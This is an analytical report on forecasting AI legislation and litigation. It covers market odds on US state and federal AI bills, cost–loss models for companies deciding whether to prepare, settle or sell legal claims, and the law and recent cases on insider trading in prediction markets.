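Dates for Manifold are those of saved copies of its odds, which change continuously.

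| Would this become law? | Date of odds | Chance | Forecasters or volume | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | 20 Sept 2024 | 23% | Manifold, 35 traders | No, vetoed | 0.05 |
| A California AI safety law in 2025 | Jan 2025 | 51% | Manifold, 10 traders | Yes, SB 53 | 0.24 |
| The same | June 2025 | 47% | Manifold, 12 traders | Yes | 0.28 |
| A New York AI safety law in 2025 | Jan 2025 | 25% | Manifold, number unknown | Yes, if the RAISE Act counts | 0.56 |
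| The same | June 2025 | 24% | Manifold, number unknown | Yes, if the RAISE Act counts | 0.58 |
| Federal ban on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill | None from before the vote | – | Manifold, 100 traders; Metaculus, 19 forecasters | No, removed 99–1 | – |
| Federal AI regulation in 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 5% | RAND Forecasting Initiative, one person | No | 0.003 |
| The same | Early Dec 2025 | 1% | RAND Forecasting Initiative, consensus | No | 0.0001 |
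| Federal override of state AI laws by 3 Jan 2027 | March 2026 | 24% | Manifold, 13 traders | Open | – |
| Federal AI safety bill by the end of 2026 | 11 May 2026 | 30% | Polymarket, $1,900 of liquidity | Open | – |
| The same | 30 May 2026 | 13% | Polymarket, $99,000 traded | Open | – |
| Federal AI safety law or executive order in 2026 | Jan 2026 | 37% | Manifold, 3 traders | Open | – |
| The same | May 2026 | 26% | Manifold, 34 traders | Open | – |

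Four of these events have both dated odds and a result. The earliest odds were 23%, 51%, 25% and 5%, so about one law would be expected to pass, and two did. If those odds were perfectly calibrated, two or more laws would still pass about 27% of the time, so the forecasters' apparent underestimate could easily be luck.

The odds of 24% to 37% on the open federal questions will instead look too high if none of those questions resolves yes by the deadline. That would still be close to a single piece of evidence, because one Congress decides most of them.

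Another selection effect is that people write forecasting questions about bills already in the news. These bills probably pass more often than federal bills overall, of which 1% to 4% pass, but the table includes far too few to show how much more often.

It also has no odds on the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI systems, which would be a better test of whether forecasters miss delays. Forecasters would have had to predict both whether the European Commission would propose a delay and whether Parliament and the member states would adopt it before the rules' original start date of 2 August 2026. Parliament and the member states finished less than five weeks before that date. If the amending law had slipped by as much as the US environmental rules discussed above, the high-risk rules would have started to apply on the original date, at least on paper. A forecaster who expected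 the delay could therefore still have been wrong about whether the rules would start in August.

### The three federal proposals

On 4 December 2026, three major proposals to regulate the most capable AI models were before the US Congress, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

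| Proposal | Main backer or status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some harms and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

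The FRONTIER Act has been before the House since at least July, when *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described an earlier version as H.R. 9925. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, so all three proposals had about a month left.

The prospects for AI bills in Congress looked poor in the autumn. Dozens of AI measures were before the two chambers (Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but senators expected none of the prominent ones to move (Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, thought the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026),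 *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Two of the three proposals come from Democrats, who are the minority in both chambers, a disadvantage that models like Nay's take into account.

Polymarket's 13% is six months old and covers any federal AI safety bill, so it is not a current price for these three. If that chance had been spread evenly over the rest of the year and no bill had passed, about 2% would have remained by 5 December.

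An even spread over the term is probably wrong, because Congress passes many of its laws near the end. Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, counts 101 laws in the first 534 days of the current Congress. It reports that earlier Congresses nearly doubled their totals after that point, so the last quarter of the term produced almost half of their laws. The most likely late route for an AI provision is the annual defence bill, where Congress was already weighing stricter controls on chip exports in December. A clause in that bill might resolve a broad question on federal AI safety law as yes, but it would not enact any of the three proposals.

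Giving the three bills a 1% or lower chance of becoming law by 3 January seems reasonable. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, but they would get new numbers, so a question that names H.R. 9925 would resolve no even if the same text became law in 2027. A longer-running Metaculus question avoids this problem by asking whether any federal law, regulation or executive order will require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. Its forecast was 35% in the second half of 2025. If the MONITOR Act became law, the question would probably resolve yes, but a much weaker executive order might also be enough.

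## How could such forecasts inform the strategy of AI companies, governments and advocates?

A forecast is valuable to a company, government or campaign group only if it could change what they do. Weather forecasters use a simple method called the cost–loss model to calculate a forecast's value to its recipient, and it also suits legal forecasts.

Suppose a state is considering an AI law. A developer can prepare now for $4 million, or do nothing and lose $20 million if the law takes effect. Preparing costs less on average if the law has more than a 20% chance of taking effect, since 20% of $20 million is $4 million. A drop in the forecast from 25% to 15% would therefore change the developer's best choice, while a larger drop, from 50% to 35%, would not.

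The model also sets an upper limit on what the developer should pay for a forecast. At a 30% chance that the law takes effect, the developer prepares, which costs $4 million. If it knew the outcome in advance, it would spend the money only in the 30% of cases where the law takes effect, or $1.2 million on average. Perfect foresight would therefore save it $2.8 million on average, and no forecast is worth more than that. Doss-Gollin (2026) does the same calculation for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, in the university lecture *Value of Imperfect Information*.

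| Chance that the law takes effect | Cost of preparing | Average cost of doing nothing | Better choice | Value of perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4m | $1m | Do nothing | $0.8m |
| 15% | $4m | $3m | Do nothing | $2.4m |
| 20% | $4m | $4m | Either | $3.2m |
| 25% | $4m | $5m | Prepare | $3.0m |
| 30% | $4m | $6m | Prepare | $2.8m |
| 50% | $4m | $10m | Prepare | $2.0m |

Real forecasts are worth less. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives half of such laws a 50% chance and the other half 10%, for an average of 30%. The developer prepares for the first half at $4 million each and ignores the second half, which costs it an average of $2 million each. Its average cost is $3 million per law, $1 million less than if it always prepared. The same forecaster is worth nothing to a developer that can prepare for $1 million, because both forecasts exceed its 5% threshold and it should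 prepare every time.

The Brier score is 0.17 in both cases. *Predictability and economic value* argues that no single score can measure a forecast's value to different users. They need the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Here, the developer prepared for 83% of the laws that took effect (the hit rate) and 36% of those that failed (the false alarm rate).

For example, Manifold traders gave New York a 25% chance of passing an AI safety law in 2025. The law passed, so the forecast scored badly, but a developer that prepares for any law with at least a 20% chance of passing would have prepared for it. The traders' 23% forecast for California's SB 1047 scored well because the governor vetoed the bill, but the same developer would have spent $4 million preparing for it.

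People also use forecasts less well than the model assumes. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models users who learn from experience whether to follow a forecast, and finds that they benefit less than ideal users would. The shortfall is largest when the cost of preparing is neither very small nor very large compared with the loss. Companies face new laws far less often than farmers face frosts, so they probably learn more slowly.

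### When to comply, and where to release

The example assumes that the developer must prepare now or not at all. If it could wait for the law to pass and then prepare in a hurry for $6 million, waiting would cost an average of $1.8 million (0.3 × $6 million). Preparing early would then make sense only if the law had more than a 67% chance of passing. Companies that put off work on the EU's high-risk rules gained 16 months when the EU postponed them, though the delay became certain less than five weeks before the rules were due to apply.

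Some steps make sense whatever the forecast. After the Supreme Court argument on President Trump's tariffs, the law firm Orrick, in *What the Supreme Court Oral Arguments Mean for Tariff Payers* (2025), told importers that a PredictIt contract on the Court striking down the tariffs had risen from 62 cents to as much as 93. It advised them to keep paying the tariffs and to keep good records so that they could claim a refund or sell the claim, which was equally good advice at either price. AI developers have a similar reason to keep records of where their training data came from, since copyright suits and disclosure laws could both require them.

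AI companies need to forecast what regulators will do when deciding whether to release a model, now that the European Commission can restrict access to a model as well as fine its maker (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The research group GovAI found that 11% of advanced language model releases were delayed or blocked in Europe compared with the United States, and attributed this to data protection rules (Euronews, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, 2026).

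If a delay costs $10 million in lost sales and an order to withdraw the model would cost $50 million, the threshold is again 20%, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an order by more than 20 percentage points. If regulators are just as likely to object in six months, the developer loses the sales and gains nothing. Keeping a model in-house may not avoid the AI Act either, since the Act may cover models that a company never releases (Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

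### Sell a legal claim or hold it

The tariff case is also the best-documented example of companies staking money on a legal forecast. Importers who had paid the tariffs could sell hedge funds the right to any refund in exchange for immediate cash.

In September 2025, when prediction markets gave importers a roughly even chance of winning the tariff case, some investors were offering as much as 20% to 30% of the tariffs paid for refund claims, according to Orrick's *Preserving and Purchasing Tariff Refund Claims* (2025). By mid-November the chance of an importer win had risen to about 75%, but claims were selling for 10 to 25 cents on the dollar, only a little more than before the argument (Transport Topics' *If Supreme Court Strikes Tariffs, Wall Street Doubts Refunds*).

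Buyers who paid 10 to 25 cents for a claim with a 75% chance of winning were valuing a win at only 13 to 33 cents. The justices had asked about the difficulty of paying refunds, and a lawyer for the importers had suggested that the Court could strike down the tariffs without ordering any. Refunds could also take years, and a seller might go bankrupt before its claim paid out.

After the ruling in February 2026, the price rose to about 40 cents and then 45, roughly double its earlier level (Emanuel (2026), in *Wall Street is betting on tariff refunds after Supreme Court ruling*). By May the first refunds were arriving, and press accounts put the price at 50 to 90 cents, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

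An importer who was offered 20 cents in November and trusted the 75% forecast was better off holding if they expected at least 27 cents from a win. In hindsight that was a low threshold, but the contract covered only the ruling, not how much a win would bring. Eric Danner, an adviser to importers, told Emanuel that the choice mostly depended on whether the company needed the cash. Two companies with the same forecast could therefore sensibly make opposite choices.

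### Settle or go to trial

Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion after the judge had ruled that its library of pirated books was not fair use, which left the trial mainly about damages. The settlement covers 482,460 books (Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*), or about $3,100 each. The plaintiffs' lawyers described $3,000 a book as four times the ordinary legal minimum (IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025)), which puts the minimum at $750. The maximum, for wilful infringement, is $150,000.

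A jury could have awarded anything from about $360 million to $72 billion. If those had been the only two possible awards, a 1.6% chance of the higher one would have made the expected award larger than the settlement, so lowering a forecast of that chance from 20% to 10% would not have changed the decision to settle. Because juries can also choose amounts in between, the useful forecast was whether the expected award would exceed $3,100 a book. Trial lawyers are poor at predicting the size of awards.

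Anthropic told the court that it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle, and Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) put the possible damages as high as $1 trillion. Damages that high would require the maximum award for nearly seven million works.

The prospect of an appeal helped Anthropic less than its odds would suggest, because the company might have had to pay before the appeal was decided. Anthropic was already appealing the decision that let three authors sue on behalf of everyone with rights in the books (ArentFox Schiff's *Judge Pauses Anthropic’s $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement*). But a defendant that loses at trial usually needs a bond to guarantee payment while it appeals, and Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the company was "very unlikely" to get one for the full possible amount (PPC Land's *Anthropic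 agrees to $1.5 billion settlement in largest copyright case*).

Anthropic fought the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled, without a trial, that the label was unlawful retaliation (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Losing would have left the label in place, so even a modest chance of winning could justify the legal bills.

The copyright choice will come up again because the law on AI training "has not been authoritatively resolved", according to Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).

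### Which bill to back, and how to write a rule

An advocacy group choosing between bills might be tempted to back the likeliest one. What matters is how much its campaign would change the chance of passage, multiplied by how much good the law would do. With invented numbers:

| Bill | Chance without the campaign | Chance with it | Value if it passes | Value of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
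| Popular bill | 90% | 91% | 10 | 0.10 |
| Contested bill | 45% | 50% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Ambitious bill | 2% | 2.5% | 50 | 0.25 |

A market price or statistical model can fill in only the first column. The second requires a group to judge its own influence, which people are likely to overestimate, as trial lawyers seem to. The first column can still help rule out options. If a campaign raises any bill's chance of passing by a tenth of its current value, it adds about three percentage points for a typical state bill and well under half a point for a typical federal one. The federal law would therefore have to do roughly ten times as much good to be worth the same effort.

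A government drafting a rule that companies will probably challenge in court has a similar choice between a broad rule and a narrow one. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*, written about US foreign policy, describes a model in which forecasters estimate each policy option's chance of success. Suppose a broad AI rule would be worth 10 if it survived, a narrow one would be worth 6, and either would be worth nothing if struck down. If lawyers give the narrow rule an 80% chance of surviving, its expected value is 4.8, and the broad rule is better only if its chance of surviving is above 48%.

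The drafters also need to know why a court might strike the rule down. If the agency skipped a required step, it can start again and issue the same rule, but better drafting will not help if Congress never gave it the power. None of the Supreme Court models predicts the grounds of a decision, so drafters still need lawyers to judge this.

### What a conditional forecast can answer

A conditional forecast answers a question such as "If this bill passes, will it survive in court?" Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* explains that when an exchange offers a market on such a question, traders get their stakes back if the bill doesn't pass. The forecast can also be calculated from two ordinary contracts. If the bill has a 20% chance of passing and a 14% chance of both passing and surviving, its chance of surviving once passed is 14/20, or 70%.

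That number may not measure the effect of passing the bill. Dynomight gives the example of a 2022 play-money market that put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other prices implied 5.4% if it did not. The no-fly zone itself might make a launch more likely, but the same prices could also arise because declaring one would reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and such leaders might do other things that raised the risk.

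The same problem affects laws. Suppose markets give a broad AI law a 70% chance of surviving in court if it passes and a narrow one 60%. Broad wording might still not be safer, because legislatures may pass broad laws only after their lawyers have found strong precedents, or after an AI disaster that also makes judges more sympathetic. A broad law passed without either would not have that advantage. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes this as the difference between observing that something happens and making it happen.

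Using a prediction market's price to make a decision can make the price less accurate. Suppose an agency promises to issue a rule only if the market price implies at least a 50% chance that the rule will survive, and the price is 55%. A trader who thinks the real chance is 40% would normally sell. But if she is right, the price will probably fall below 50%, the agency will drop the rule, and she will only get her money back. Traders like her therefore have little reason to bet, so the price stays too high.

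Dynomight's remedy is to make some decisions at random. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the bets are cancelled and they decide as they like, using the market prices if they wish. On 20, the bets stand and a coin flip determines the decision. Few governments would regulate by coin toss, but one could choose at random which companies to inspect first. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested betting only on votes so close that they are practically decided by chance. The House passed its ban on state AI laws by a single vote, which would have been close enough.

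Hanson proposed in 2000 using markets like these to choose policies, a system he called futarchy. Optimism, a blockchain project, tried it in 2025. A play-money market and a grants council each picked five projects to receive 100,000 of its tokens, aiming to attract more deposits to its networks (Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*). Deposits grew more for the market's picks than for the council's over about three months. But growth before the grants seemed to explain later growth, and the sample was too small to establish causation (Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*).

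### When people act on the forecast

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts of court rulings can lead people to change the outcome. For example, forecasters might give an 80% chance that a court will strike down a proposed AI rule. If the agency narrows the rule in response and the court upholds it, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get, even though it helped the agency avoid losing in court.

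Question writers can avoid this by asking what would happen if the agency published the draft unchanged. But then nobody can score the forecast if the agency revises the draft in response. Useful forecasts may therefore have a worse track record than forecasts that everyone ignored, or no track record at all.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. A published 80% chance of defeat might attract more plaintiffs and better-funded lawyers, making defeat even more likely. A developer that sees a 70% chance of losing may settle, which removes the case from the record of rulings. These effects can occur without anyone deliberately distorting the odds. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that they are why evidence about markets that only predict does not carry over to markets used to make decisions.

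A yes-or-no question can also miss the part of a ruling that people would act on. In *Bartz*, for example, the court held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and discard the originals, which gave other developers practical guidance on how to obtain books. Appeals can take years, so a developer planning its next three models may need a forecast of an appeal that nobody has filed yet.

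### Should anyone rely on public markets?

The argument for using prediction markets is that they are fast, as with the tariffs, and free to read. Asterisk (2026) published an analysis of 6,797 potentially useful contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket by the founder of FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company. He rates the 196 tariff contracts, with $144 million in trades, as the most valuable of the policy contracts because businesses could act on them.

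Markets can also insure against an outcome. Rich (2026), writing for the libertarian Reason Foundation in *Prediction markets for the future*, defends them as a way to manage financial risk as well as to forecast. Kalshi says an unnamed hospitality group used a $60,000 trade to offset the revenue it would lose if the Los Angeles Dodgers missed the World Series (Rogelberg (2026), in *Prediction markets are now ‘bespoke insurance’ for businesses*).

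An AI developer could not yet do the same at any significant scale. To cover a $20 million loss at 25 cents a contract, it would need 20 million contracts costing $5 million, which is more than preparing for the law would cost in the example above. Trading in existing contracts on AI bills is far too thin for a purchase that size.

One argument against relying on prediction markets for strategy is that people mostly trade on other subjects. About 90% of Kalshi's volume is sport, according to Asterisk. Policy contracts attracted $1.42 billion, but nearly half of that went to contracts on a government shutdown, a nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, and a ban on TikTok. The AI contracts are mostly about which lab will have the top model on a given date, as judged by user votes, and according to the analysis they are too poor to guide a choice of supplier or regulation. An agency's decision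 to drop an inquiry, or a court's reading of one clause, will rarely interest enough traders to produce a price.

One of its findings is more encouraging for legal forecasts. Contracts with more trading were more accurate, but only among those that ran for at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. Lawsuits and bills often last that long. But the typical policy contract attracts only about $30,000, and accuracy has not improved since early 2025. The author expects chatbots to replace these markets, partly because chatbots can answer follow-up questions, but also sells a rival product, which is a reason to discount that prediction somewhat.

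The Roosevelt Institute's *Prediction Markets Across Sports, Media, and Finance* raises a different worry, that media and financial firms are building the exchanges into their work in ways that will be hard to undo.

A market price is a good starting point for a case like the tariffs, where trading is heavy and the contract's rules match the decision. Few contracts on AI law meet either condition. For most AI law questions, a company would do better to start from base rates, ask several lawyers with no stake in the case for probabilities, and record them so it can score them later.

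### Who has used forecasts, and what happened

Governments have tried crowd forecasting for years, but there is little evidence that it changed their decisions. RAND ran the largest recent American programme for public policy. It relaunched an older platform in 2024, aiming to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on US policy questions (RAND (2024)), but the programme has since closed. RAND's archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions over seven seasons, including those of the programme's predecessors.

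That is a long record of accuracy. But the archive preserves rankings and resolved questions, which can't show whether any official did something differently.

Elsewhere, low uptake seems to be due more to the institutions than to the forecasts. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, interviewed policy experts and former analysts about what would make forecasting platforms useful, and considered the British government's internal platform, Cosmic Bazaar, as a possible model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends including crowd forecasts in regular US intelligence briefings. It attributes the failure of earlier attempts largely to internal politics, and recommends that agencies present forecasts as an addition to analysts' work so that analysts do not see them as a replacement.

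A former chief technology officer of Metaculus writes in Asterisk that its thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years had minimal effect on institutions. Metaculus also offered conditional questions, of the kind a legislator would want, but those did not catch on either. He also built Google's current internal prediction market, and describes the trials of such markets at Google, Microsoft and the CIA as small, with mixed success.

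The organisers of a Czech project met public bodies several times to find out which decisions they faced before writing two to four questions on each problem. About 100 forecasters on average discussed and answered the questions over three weeks, and the organisers took the results back to the officials (*Forecasting in the Czech public administration*). This approach fits fp21's warning that forecasts may have little effect on policymakers who took no part in producing them. The published findings are preliminary, and the organisers were still helping officials use the forecasts when they wrote up the project.

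Measuring how forecasts affect decisions would take little effort. The Federation of American Scientists recommends reviewing how forecasts influenced decisions and how those decisions turned out. An agency or company could start by writing down, before it sees a forecast, its current choice and the probability at which it would switch.

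## What happens when people with inside information trade on legal outcomes?

A company that plans around a market price should also consider who is trading. Some people who could bet on a ruling, a fine or a bill already know the outcome, or know far more about it than the public does. They have material nonpublic information, which would move the price but is not known to the public.

### Who knows a legal outcome early

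| Who | What they may know before the public | Main source of their duty to keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Their own votes and draft rulings, sometimes for months | Judicial conduct codes |
| Law clerks and other court staff | Much the same, and when the ruling will come out | Conduct codes and, at the Supreme Court, signed agreements |
| Jurors | How the deliberations are going, and the verdict | The judge's instructions |
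| The parties' lawyers | Settlement talks, sealed evidence, mock jury results | Duties to the client and the court |
| Agency staff | Draft rules, planned lawsuits, announcement dates | Federal ethics rules |
| Legislators and their staff | Unpublished bill text, private vote counts | Ethics rules and a 2012 law on trading |
| Company employees | Settlement offers, subpoenas, replies to regulators | Employment contracts |

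Supreme Court insiders probably hold their advantage the longest. The justices normally vote within days of an argument, and their clerks then help draft the opinions. In the tariff case, the public waited 15 weeks for the result. Just after the argument, a bet that paid $1 if the government lost cost about 75 cents, so someone who knew the outcome could have made 33% by February. Buying in early January, when the price briefly fell to about 55 cents, would have made 82%. Inside information is worth most when the public expects the wrong outcome. If the justices had voted the other way, a 25-cent bet on the government would have paid back four times its cost.

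A juror's advantage usually lasts minutes or hours, because courts announce a verdict soon after the jury reaches it. Agency and company insiders may know things that outsiders can't estimate. FTC staff know whether the inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI is heading towards a lawsuit, while outsiders have no usable base rate for that. Employees who have read the European Commission's questions to the two companies know whether those questions were formal requests, which could decide how a forecasting question on enforcement resolves.

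### When trading on a secret is illegal

US law allows some trades on secret information. The main federal rule against fraud in event contracts is Rule 180.1, which the CFTC adopted in 2011. It covers futures, other commodity transactions and swaps. Swaps are, broadly, contracts whose payment depends on a price, a rate or an event.

Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, explain that the rule does not require traders to disclose everything they know. Someone can hold material nonpublic information, trade on it and break no federal rule. The trade becomes illegal if the trader deceptively obtained or used the information in breach of a duty to the person or body it came from. Lawyers call this misappropriation. To prove it, the CFTC has to establish four things:

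- The trader had material nonpublic information.
- The trader already owed its source a duty of trust and confidence, for example under a law, an agreement or a job.
- The trader breached that duty by trading on the information or by tipping off someone else.
- The trader acted intentionally or recklessly.

Stock market law goes further, because a company's insiders also owe a duty to its shareholders. The CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller, has said that this "classical" theory of insider trading is unlikely to apply to event contracts because they have no shareholders (Samuel, Leonard and colleagues, 2026, *Insider Trading In Prediction Markets*). Commodity markets have also long depended on traders who use private knowledge of their own business, such as a grain company that sells wheat futures because it expects a good harvest.

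The first major misappropriation case under the rule, in 2015, concerned Motazedi, a gasoline trader whose job gave him a duty to his employer. He placed 12 trades for himself ahead of the company's orders and arranged another 34 between his own accounts and the company's, making over $200,000.

In a court case, the test can treat two people with the same knowledge differently. A clerk who bets on a ruling after seeing the draft breaches a duty to the court. A stranger who overhears the clerk discussing the draft in a restaurant has no such duty, so the stranger's bet would probably not violate Rule 180.1. A lawyer with no role in the case who predicts the ruling from the oral argument is doing research, as was the French trader known as Theo, who reportedly made over $80 million on the 2024 presidential election using polls he had commissioned.

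The rules are less clear when an AI developer trades on its own secrets. Suppose it has privately decided to settle a copyright suit and buys contracts that pay out if the case settles. Misappropriation would be difficult to show because the developer didn't steal the information. But it can make the contracts pay out, which the CFTC treats as possible manipulation.

A 2010 law also prohibits government insiders from trading on nonpublic information from their work. Lawyers call it the "Eddie Murphy Rule" after the film *Trading Places*, in which two brokers try to profit from a stolen crop report. In 2012, Congress extended it to its own members and staff and to judges and court employees. A court clerk who used inside information to bet on a ruling could therefore face charges under both this rule and Rule 180.1.

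### Exchange rules go further

An exchange can ban people from trading because of their position, without proving that they misused inside information. Kalshi bars salaried campaign staff from trading on elections and checks customers' names against federal campaign records, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Polymarket has said its terms already bar lawmakers.

In February 2026 the CFTC publicised two cases in which Kalshi had investigated and punished traders. In one, a video editor had allegedly traded on advance knowledge of his employer's YouTube videos, which is ordinary misappropriation. In the other, a political candidate had traded on his own election. Samuel and colleagues point out that the CFTC treated the candidate's trades as a possible manipulative scheme, a theory that requires neither secret information nor a breach of duty. According to Gibson Dunn's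 *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026), the agency's advisory covers both direct and indirect influence over an event.

On that reasoning, a judge who bet on their own ruling would be in trouble even without any rule on secrecy. A lawyer who bet on a client's trial might be too, since the lawyer can affect the outcome by settling, conceding a point or arguing badly.

The CFTC calls the exchanges its first line of defence. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026. The increase may reflect more insiders, more trading or more staff looking for insiders, so it is weak evidence of how common insider trading is. Exchanges have a commercial reason to look, because customers who expect to lose to insiders will leave. But they also earn money from trading volume. An exchange can see only its own customers' trades, whereas the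 CFTC can compare trading across the exchanges it regulates.

### The known cases

| Trader | Subject of the trades | Reported profit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gannon Van Dyke, US Army master sergeant | Capture of Nicolás Maduro, on Polymarket | $409,881 | Pleaded not guilty; jury selection began on 7 December 2026 |
| Michele Spagnuolo, Google employee | Google search trends, on Polymarket | More than $1 million | Prosecutors charged him in May 2026 |
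| Teleprompter operator employed by the federal government | President Trump's speeches, on Kalshi | About $90,000 | Kalshi said that it was working with the CFTC on the case |

Van Dyke's trial is the first for insider trading on a prediction market, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026). Prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the raid that captured Maduro, then Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. They say he spent about $33,934 on 13 trades between 27 December and 2 January, including bets that Maduro would be out of power by the end of January. If he held every contract until it paid $1, his average price was about 8 cents.

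Gannon Van Dyke faces five charges, including commodities fraud, wire fraud and theft of nonpublic government information. The most serious fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison (Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026)). His lawyers plan to argue that few people regarded such trading by military personnel as illegal or improper. Prosecutors want the judge to limit that argument unless Van Dyke can show that he knew about other people's bets when he placed his own.

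The defence also argued that the commodities law did not cover the contracts because they were not swaps. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground but left the question for trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). The answer also matters for bets on court rulings, because the definition of a swap helps determine whether Rule 180.1 and the Eddie Murphy Rule apply to them. A wire fraud charge does not depend on whether the contracts are swaps.

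The Google case may also clarify how far US agencies can police trading abroad, according to lawyers at the firm Akin in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*. That would matter for the EU's AI Act, since the people who know first about a European investigation mostly work in Brussels.

Google is also a leading AI developer, though its employee's alleged bets were about what people searched for. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, another developer, had dismissed an employee for using the company's confidential information on prediction markets.

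The teleprompter case, described in Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches*, shows that people in minor jobs can have inside information. The operator could apparently read the president's speeches in advance but did not decide what they said. Similarly, many more people see a ruling or draft regulation before it is published than decide what it says.

### Has anyone bet on a ruling they already knew?

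None of these cases concerns a court ruling, and the letters asking the courts to ban such bets do not cite one that does. The nearest precedent involved shares. In 1919 Ashton Embry, a clerk to Justice Joseph McKenna, resigned after accusations that he had tipped off speculators about a coming Supreme Court ruling against the Southern Pacific railway company. Prosecutors charged him but eventually dropped the case.

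The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because an insider who bets small amounts and wins once looks like a lucky customer. Prices provide a little more evidence. If insiders had bet heavily on the tariff ruling, the price of a government win should have fallen towards zero between the argument and the decision, but it was about the same on the last morning as just after the argument. Insiders could still have traded in amounts too small to notice.

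Confidential papers have leaked from the Supreme Court. In 2022 someone leaked the draft opinion that overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and in April 2026 the *New York Times* published more than a dozen pages of the justices' internal deliberations. Both sets of papers went to reporters, and there is no sign that the leakers wanted to make money.

A letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cites a report that suspected insider accounts won 98% of their bets on the Iran war and made $2.4 million. If investigators picked out those accounts partly because they kept winning, a high win rate would be expected. Some of the accounts may have belonged to insiders, but the win rate alone does not prove it.

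### The push for a ban in the courts

On 30 April 2026 the Senate unanimously changed its rules to bar senators and their staff from trading on prediction markets. The resolution also urged the House, the executive branch and the courts to adopt similar restrictions. The next day Gabe Roth (2026), who runs the advocacy group Fix the Court, asked the Supreme Court and the lower federal courts to adopt such restrictions. He accepted that judges who bet on their own cases would probably violate their existing codes of conduct, but wanted an explicit ban because of recent leaks.

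In July two senior Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee, Jamie Raskin and Hank Johnson, made a request to the Administrative Office of the US Courts similar to the one described in Courthouse News' *Advocates urge Supreme Court to ban judges from cashing in*. They noted that people could already bet on the outcomes of cases, the length of opinions and the date of a justice's retirement. Courthouse News reported that the Administrative Office declined to comment and the Supreme Court did not respond.

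A week later Senator Chris Van Hollen (2026) questioned Justices Elena Kagan and Amy Coney Barrett about it at a hearing on the Court's budget. Barrett said ethics rules already prohibited using confidential Court information for financial gain. Kagan said the prohibition applied to every Court employee and agreed to look for loopholes, calling the issue "super important" (Marotta (2026), in *The Justices Return to Capitol Hill After Seven Years Away*). Van Hollen then wrote to Chief Justice John Roberts, asking him to ban the practice expressly and announce the ban publicly.

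The justices are right that the codes already forbid the worst conduct. Under their code, they should not use nonpublic information from their judicial work for any purpose unrelated to their duties. The code for judicial employees prohibits them from using confidential information from their work for personal gain. Arizona's chief justice took the same position about the state's courts, but also reminded staff that they may not bet on confidential information or share it with friends and family (Timmer, 2026, in *Arizona's Judicial Branch, Its Codes of Conduct and Prediction Markets*).

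Van Hollen objects that these rules do not cover bets made without inside information. A judge could bet on an election using only the news and later have to rule on a dispute about it. A judge who had bet on whether Congress would pass an AI law might have money at stake when a company challenged that law in court. Above the Law points out that the justices may also hear cases on the regulation of prediction markets.

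An outright ban is also easier to enforce, because nobody has to prove what the trader knew or why they traded. Judges and clerks would give up very little. But Roth concedes that a ban could not stop someone from passing a tip to a friend. Rule 180.1 can apply to tips, if investigators can trace the trade back to the source.

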